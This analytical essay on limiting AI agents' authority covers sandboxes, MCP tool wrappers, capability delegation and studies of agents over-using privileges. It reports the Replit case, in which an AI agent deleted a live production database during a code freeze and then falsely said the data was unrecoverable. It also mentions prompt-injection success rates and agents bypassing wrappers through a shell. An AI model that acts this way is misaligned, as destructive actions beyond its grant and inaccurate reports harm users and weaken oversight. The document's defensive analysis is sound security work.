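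Google kept Linux for Agent Substrate, its system for running large numbers of agents on shared machines. *Sandboxing Untrusted AI Agents at Scale* (2026), from Google, announced in November that the company was donating Agent Substrate and gVisor to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. Each agent session has its own files, memory and network rules. Agents in interactive sessions spend 90 to 95% of their time waiting, so Agent Substrate saves idle sessions to storage and restores them in less than half a second when needed, much as KeyKOS restored running programs from a checkpoint.

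gVisor isolates the session from the machine underneath. It's a kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles most Linux system calls itself, so the host's kernel has to deal with far fewer requests from untrusted code. Existing Linux tools mostly work unchanged. Fuchsia's Starnix does a similar job on a different kernel, and programs inside either one keep the ambient authority that Linux gives them.

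Letting a program such as Git open any file by name matters less for agents than it did for desktop programs, because a platform can create a new sandbox for each agent task and put only that task's files in it. This doesn't help much when the task needs a large collection of files. Odersky and colleagues note that coding agents often receive a whole project directory, which may contain passwords and secret keys.

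A sandbox also doesn't limit what an agent can do with an account token inside it. If Ann's invoice agent ran in gVisor with her full mail token, it could no longer reach the files on her laptop, but it could still read all her mail and send messages to anyone. Capabilities would have to govern what passes in and out of the sandbox, which is mostly tool calls.

Tool calls are much easier to control than system calls. An MCP call contains the name of a tool and a set of labelled arguments, so one program can inspect every call before it reaches a server. MCP is also new enough to change. In July 2026 its developers removed sessions and the opening exchange between client and server, in an update that *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) calls the biggest since MCP's launch. They also promised at least twelve months' notice before removing old features, whereas decades-old POSIX programs still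 depend on open() working as it always has.

The protocol may not stay this easy to change. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, and each new server adds to the software that a later change could break.

The July version also shows that a reference in a protocol doesn't have to carry authority. A server that must keep state between calls, such as a shopping cart, now gives the model a handle to pass back as an argument. The handle resembles a capability, but Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers that use authorization from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity, and advises tying each handle to a user. These measures guard against an attacker guessing or stealing a handle. E had a similar weakness between machines, where references travelled as data. An MCP handle is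 more exposed because it passes through the model's conversation.

Agents that operate a screen don't have this narrow interface. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that rules for individual tools don't suit agents that use a browser, a phone or a whole computer. The later AC4A can hide parts of a web page, but only after somebody has described that page. The POSIX obstacle therefore returns for shells and screens, while tool calls largely avoid it. Using a fresh sandbox for each task makes the shell more manageable.

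### Wrapping a service or changing it

The easiest way to convert a tool server is to leave it unchanged and put a wrapper in front of it. The MCP server for Ann's mail would keep its full token, and the wrapper would let the agent send mail only to the accountant. Anyone can write such a wrapper without the mail company's help.

TACIT's shared library has only about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each area of work, such as airline bookings, needs a few hundred more to describe its tools, about as many as the descriptions they replace. But Capsicum showed that line counts can leave out most of the work. Wrappers also take work that line counts don't measure, because somebody has to decide what each function and argument allows.

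Suresh and Gao found that some errors allowed too much and others too little. With GPT-4o, an older model, 5.1% of the AgentDojo attacks still succeeded against AgentCap. Some used an argument that the policy didn't protect, and others used a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. In a separate customer service policy, contradictory rules prevented any agent from deleting a customer record. Suresh and Gao's analysis tool caught that mistake before the policy went into use. Joe-E's designers had to make the same kind of judgement about Java's libraries, although an MCP server usually offers far fewer functions.

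Wrappers also need maintenance. Sharma and Grossman wrote one for Outlook's web calendar without Microsoft's involvement, but a page redesign could break it. They consider writing and maintaining these descriptions AC4A's most significant practical limitation.

A wrapper also works only if the agent can't bypass it, so AgentCap's guarantees depend on every call passing through the wrapper. If the agent has a shell and Ann's mail token is in a file the shell can read, the agent can contact the mail service directly. A platform that adds wrappers but leaves the shell running as Ann therefore gains very little protection.

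Changing the service would remove the need for a broad token. Under Semgrep's proposal, a server would list the permissions it can grant, and an agent would request one for its task, such as reading one folder of reports for the next hour. The agent could pass a weaker version of that permission to another agent. In the three phases Semgrep suggests, servers would first advertise the permissions, then accept them alongside the old kind of access, and finally require them, with broad "legacy" grants for services that hadn't changed. Capsicum has remained optional for more than a decade, so the second phase could last a long time.

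Each service's owner would have to do this work, but every platform could then use the result. If platforms write their own wrappers instead, they may repeat the work and make different mistakes. Wrapping is the more likely starting point because platforms can do it without anyone's permission, and it's enough for services with a few easily described functions.

### Does AI make conversion cheaper?

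AI can probably write most of the code for either approach. Odersky and colleagues say that agents can help write wrappers from existing tool descriptions, which people would review before use. They didn't measure how much time this saves or how many mistakes the agents make. AC4A uses a model to turn a request such as "grant access to calendar for July" into a formal permission that the user can check.

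The nearest thing to a measurement of compatibility is Suresh and Gao's comparison of AgentCap's handwritten policies with Progent's, which GPT-4o wrote for each task. The two systems stopped about the same share of attacks. Without attacks, agents completed 78% of tasks with AgentCap and 68% with Progent, whose policies often blocked legitimate values that the model hadn't anticipated. Under attack, the rates were 75% and 60%. Suresh and Gao designed AgentCap, and GPT-4o is far behind current models, so the gap may be much smaller today.

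Better models won't remove the need to check the wrappers they write, because excess permissions are harder to notice than missing ones. If a wrapper allows too little, a task fails and somebody fixes it, but if it allows too much, every task still works and ordinary tests pass. An AI system that revises a wrapper until the tests pass will therefore tend to add missing permissions and leave excess ones in place. Developers can add tests that attempt forbidden actions, but only for actions they know should be forbidden.

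AI helps least where the obstacle is permission to make the change. It could write a version of Ann's mail service that issues single-recipient capabilities, but only the company that runs the service can deploy it.

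## Agent platforms: incentives, unfamiliarity and the limits of capabilities

Ann's mail company could offer a capability that lets an agent send one message to one person, but the company would pay for the work while most of the benefit would go to Ann and the platform that runs her agent. CHERI's suppliers had a similar problem, with each waiting for the others to act first. Some agent platforms don't have to wait, because they own the resources their agents work on. Replit, for example, narrowed its agent's access within days of a public failure.

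### The Replit deletion

Replit lets people build and run applications by describing them to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing it on an app of his own. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he managed to recover it. (An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) calls the loss permanent, which seems to be wrong.)

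According to SaaStr, Lemkin's team had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. These were text in the model's conversation and did not limit what it could do. SaaStr considered the biggest problem to be that Replit used a single database for both development and live data, which SaaStr hadn't realised. An agent that could experiment on the app could therefore also delete its customers' records.

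Replit now gives each published app two databases. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can change the development database but can only read a copy of the live one. In the terms used earlier, Replit attenuated the agent's access.

### Who gains from a narrow grant

Platform vendors have a reason to give agents broad access. As Fortune noted, they increasingly sell agents as able to write and deploy software on their own, and an agent that keeps stopping to request access looks less capable.

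Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, offer a simple model of this trade-off. They use it to explain why language models call more tools than they need, but it fits a vendor's choice of permissions too. Let *p* be the probability that a task needs a particular permission. Leaving out a permission that the task needs costs *m*, and including one that it doesn't need costs *e*. Including the permission has the lower expected cost when *pm* > (1 − *p*)*e*, which is the same as

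*p* > *e* / (*e* + *m*)

If the two mistakes harm the vendor equally, the threshold is 50%. If a failed task does nine times as much harm as an excess permission, the threshold falls to 10%, and the vendor should include permissions that most tasks never use. A customer who could lose a database would set *e* much higher. Vendors suffer some of the customer's harm through bad publicity, which probably explains Replit's quick response, but they suffer much less when nobody traces a leak to the agent.

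Customers also push for broad access. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, a user understood the reasons for separate databases but found them "a little annoying" and wanted to go back. One reply suggested connecting the live app to the development database, and another described having the agent write a script to copy development data into the live one. Either would restore much of the authority that Replit had taken away. One thread is weak evidence of how many customers feel this way, but it shows how easily users can undo a safe default.

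Most agents act on accounts that belong to other companies, and those companies have less reason to help. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, argues that existing standards can record who passed authority to whom but don't force the authority to narrow at each step. To issue narrow grants, a service therefore has to build part of the mechanism itself, and platforms may not use it.

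Blocking agents is easier than offering them a limited interface. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* reports that website owners increasingly rely on blanket blocking and CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors, because they have no way to specify what agents may do. It proposes a small file that lists the permitted interactions, so that a site could block only the agents that disobey. The file would take little work to write, but it isn't a capability, because it gives an agent no new access and depends on the agent's developer to respect it. A shop that wants agents to buy from it has a motive to go further and offer them a limited interface, but a site funded by advertising to human readers probably doesn't.

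There is little evidence that the businesses that suffer the losses are demanding narrower grants, though they ought to be the ones doing so. Shaping Tomorrow's *Identity Before Capability* (2026) cites a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business leaders, in which 74% expected at least moderate use of agents by 2027 and 21% had a mature system for governing them. This shows that companies lack controls, but not that they refuse to buy agents without them. Public accounts of losses are also mostly individual stories like Lemkin's, which don't show how common or how large such losses are.

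Insurers would have good reason to charge more for an agent with broad access, but there is little public sign that they do. They would need enough claims to price the risk and some way to check what a customer's agents can reach. Regulators are at an early stage. Shaping Tomorrow reports that NIST, the US standards agency, asked in February 2026 for comments on applying identity standards to agents, with a practice guide to follow. Better identification would help a company find out which agent deleted a database but would not prevent the deletion.

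### What developers still have to understand

Joe-E's designers expected programmers to need training. When a model writes the code, the programmer no longer has to know the syntax or remember which library methods are forbidden. In *Reparo* (2026), models wrote access-control policies for 228 software projects. After the models repaired errors reported by an automatic checker, 99% to 100% of the policies were valid. "Valid" means only that the policy language's checker accepted them, so a valid policy could still let every customer read every invoice.

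So developers still have to judge what an agent should be allowed to do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115. They were generally comfortable granting limited, low-risk access and were stricter about sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. These preferences are close to least privilege, and they didn't require capability theory. The practitioners had more trouble seeing what agents did behind the scenes, including how they used data. A platform that listed the capabilities an agent holds would help, although the list wouldn't show what the agent had done with them.

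### What users hand over

Ordinary users have to make similar judgements without a developer's knowledge. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent's actions. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action. For another, a model reviewed the actions. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

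The standing rules did worst, blocking 20 percentage points less of the excessive actions than approving each action, and 14.5 points less than the model's review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was already working, and they then tended to approve what it requested. The 35 people in this group faced seven excessive actions each. About 60% of these actions (148) went ahead, 133 of them with a human's approval. The three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show exactly why the rules performed badly.

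Other evidence suggests that people grant too much. In the user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), 97% of participants shared more data than was appropriate at least once. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, cite Anthropic's finding that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but a person who accepts nearly everything is unlikely to study each one. Anthropic responded with a mode in which models decide which actions to approve. According to Tu and Tu, this mode missed 17% of 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's own test, and up to 81% in an outside stress test.

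These results are evidence against permission prompts more than against capabilities. The Mac's file chooser grants access without a separate prompt, and Ann's choice of an accountant could work the same way. This doesn't help when she can't know at the start what the agent will need, which is common with agents. If the platform then falls back on prompts, it has all the problems Yan measured.

### Whether models choose the least authority

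A model could choose the permissions instead. Researchers tested this several times in 2026, mostly by offering a model a narrow option and a broad one, either of which was enough for the task.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in 544 scenarios with six tools each. Three tools had low privileges and three had high privileges, and any of them could complete the task. The low-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary faults, such as a connection error. A careful agent would retry or switch to another low-privilege tool. Six models used a high-privilege tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios, while GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only five scenarios, but it moved to one in 13 scenarios after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two.

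*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates, even with stronger models. Ten models first picked a "skill", a set of written instructions for a kind of task, from a library of 20. Between 35.5% and 52.7% of the choices failed, nearly always because the model picked a skill with more privilege than the request required. In a separate test, the models were given the right skill and had to pick tools that stayed within it. They failed 45% to 67% of the time. Li and colleagues neither told the models to minimise privilege nor showed them the privilege levels, so the test measured the models' default behaviour more than their ability.

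An agent's use of unnecessary tools depends heavily on how the request is worded. An agent asked to check a bank balance, for example, might also fetch the transaction history and card details. Zhang and colleagues wrote precise, moderate and vague versions of the same requests, all of which needed the same tools. The seven models they tested called almost exactly the tools they needed when the requests were precise, but about 2.7 times as many when they were vague. Newer models may do better, but even a better model can't always tell what a user wants from a vague request.

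Training helps, but mainly on tasks similar to the training tasks. Tu and Tu trained a small model to avoid excess authority, which reduced its rate of such errors on their own tasks from 4.56% to 0.79%. On Yang and colleagues' test, its rate of overuse barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%. It fell to 38% after further training on tasks in the style of that test.

Giving models an exact list of permitted tools substantially reduced the excess in Zhang and colleagues' tests, without making the models miss tools they needed. *SudoBench* (2026) similarly puts a list of permissions in the model's instructions and tells it to refuse anything else. But like Lemkin's warnings, a list in the instructions works only if the model follows it. A capability platform would enforce the list outside the model, but someone would still have to write it.

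Two projects decide what an agent may do in a separate step before it starts work. *CAPMAS* (2026) trained a model to predict the privileges a request needs, and the best version predicted the exact set about 91% of the time. It had seen descriptions of all the available functions in training, as a company's own system might. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) derives rules from the wording of the user's task, including details such as the amount and recipient of a payment. It blocked all 634 calls that fell outside the tasks. All 100 tasks finished without the system asking the user anything, but only after the researchers had refined the wording. With the original wording, the system had to ask the user about 29 tasks because they left some detail open.

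In this design a model's mistake usually does little damage, because the system blocks every call that no rule permits. If a rule is missing, the system stops a legitimate payment and asks the user about it. This is a better division of labour than letting the agent pick its own tools, and CaMeL applies a similar idea by separating planning from reading. The drawback is that users face more questions, which people answer badly.

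### The Decentralized Identity Foundation's two positions

When an agent works for one company and uses services at another, neither company can manage all the permissions. The Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry group for identity standards, has published one argument that delegation across companies needs capabilities and another that capabilities aren't enough.

*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, argues for capabilities. Suppose Alice lets Bob, who works elsewhere, read a file by adding him to its access list. If Bob wants Carol's help, he has to ask Alice to add her too. If Alice is away, he will probably lend Carol his password. Alice then can't cut off Carol without cutting off Bob, and her records don't show which of them used the file. Agents make this worse, because some exist for only a few seconds and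 nobody can keep adding them to lists and removing them.

The draft's alternative is for the request itself to carry proof of authorization.

1. Alice gives Bob a delegation to read the file.
2. Bob makes a delegation for Carol, which can't allow more than his own.
3. Carol sends her request with the whole chain attached.
4. Alice's system checks each link. It doesn't need an account for Carol.

Alice or Bob can cancel one link without affecting other people's access. If Carol misuses the file, Alice holds Bob responsible, and Bob can hold Carol responsible.

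Bucci and colleagues concede that capabilities passed between organisations depend on secrets, and nobody knows whether a language model can be trusted to keep one. Alan Karp, the draft's editor, suggests having an ordinary program hold the secrets and use them on the agent's behalf. The KeyKOS kernel protected keys from programs in a similar way.

Deville presents the other position in *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale*, an article based on interviews with members of DIF's working group on agents. Suppose an agent books a rental car to meet a flight, and then the flight becomes unavailable. The agent has to cancel the car, but nobody could have given it a capability to cancel that booking before the booking existed. A capability to cancel any booking would be too broad. Deville's solution is to give each agent an identity as well as capabilities. When the agent books the car, the rental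 company issues a capability to cancel that one booking, which only that agent can use.

The car rental example is weaker than it looks, because a rental company could return a cancellation capability with each booking, whoever the agent is, just as a process that creates an object in seL4 receives a capability to it. Tying the cancellation capability to an identity protects it from theft, but it could also prevent a replacement agent from cancelling the car, and Deville says some agents last only about 15 minutes.

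Deville's "patchwork problem" is more serious. One source might give an agent permission to read confidential data, and another might give it permission to publish. Each grant is reasonable, but together they allow a leak that nobody approved. Giving the agent an identity helps an investigator connect the two grants afterwards. Preventing the leak requires a rule about which capabilities one agent may hold together, which is the old problem of confinement.

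The two positions are closer than their conclusions suggest. Karp contributed to both documents, and the draft would also hold someone accountable for every delegation, but not the agent, on the grounds that punishing a program that lasts a few seconds achieves nothing.

### Harm within a valid grant

Even if every service had perfect capabilities, one objection would remain. Snoeck, in *Capabilities Can't See Your Agent's Objective*, points out that Replit's agent had legitimate credentials and that deleting the data was within their scope. A permission determines what an agent may do, but it can't be used to check whether a permitted action still serves the user's purpose. Snoeck accepts that the agent's permissions were too broad but thinks focusing on them is a mistake, because agents sometimes need such permissions to do their work.

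In the Replit case, narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion no matter what the model decided to do. Lemkin's agent was building an app, which doesn't require deleting live customer records. Replit's redesign is the best evidence of this, because its agent now builds apps without write access to the live database.

Capabilities could also have enforced the code freeze. SaaStr complained that nobody could enforce a freeze on Replit's platform, and doubted that the new planning mode would change this. If the agent had reached the code and the database through a forwarder like Redell's, Lemkin could have switched off its write access during the freeze and restored it afterwards.

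The reply works whenever the harmful action isn't part of the task and somebody can set the boundary in advance, which seems to be true of many excessive actions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) checked agents for unwanted side effects. In one set of tasks, 103 of 148 unauthorised writes changed something the agent had no permission to touch, and a capability limited to the right records would have stopped them. The other 45 were extra operations on records the agent was allowed to change, so stopping them would take separate capabilities for different operations.

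One of Snoeck's own examples also supports narrower grants. One of his agents prepares him for meetings and reads his private messages, and another writes a weekly summary for his team and should read only public channels. Both have access to the same tools. A platform can express that difference in purpose quite well by giving each agent different capabilities.

The reply fails when the task needs the dangerous authority. Suppose Lemkin had asked the agent to remove duplicate customers from the live database. The agent would need permission to delete customers, and nothing in the capability would identify which records are duplicates. A capability limited to 50 deletions would reduce the damage from a mistake but might also stop the agent halfway through a legitimate job. Bucci and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with an agent that pays bills. It needs permission to move money,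 and might use that permission to make a risky investment. Allowing payments only to known suppliers would rule out the investment, but the agent could still pay the same bill twice.

Some risk of this kind remains on Replit. When a user publishes an app, Replit updates the live database with any structural changes the agent made to the development database, such as removing a column. If the agent renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename, the data in that column is lost. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy and waits for approval. The agent can no longer delete live data directly, but it can still propose a deletion that the user may approve without reading closely. The user would then have to rely on a good backup, which is also what saved Lemkin's data.
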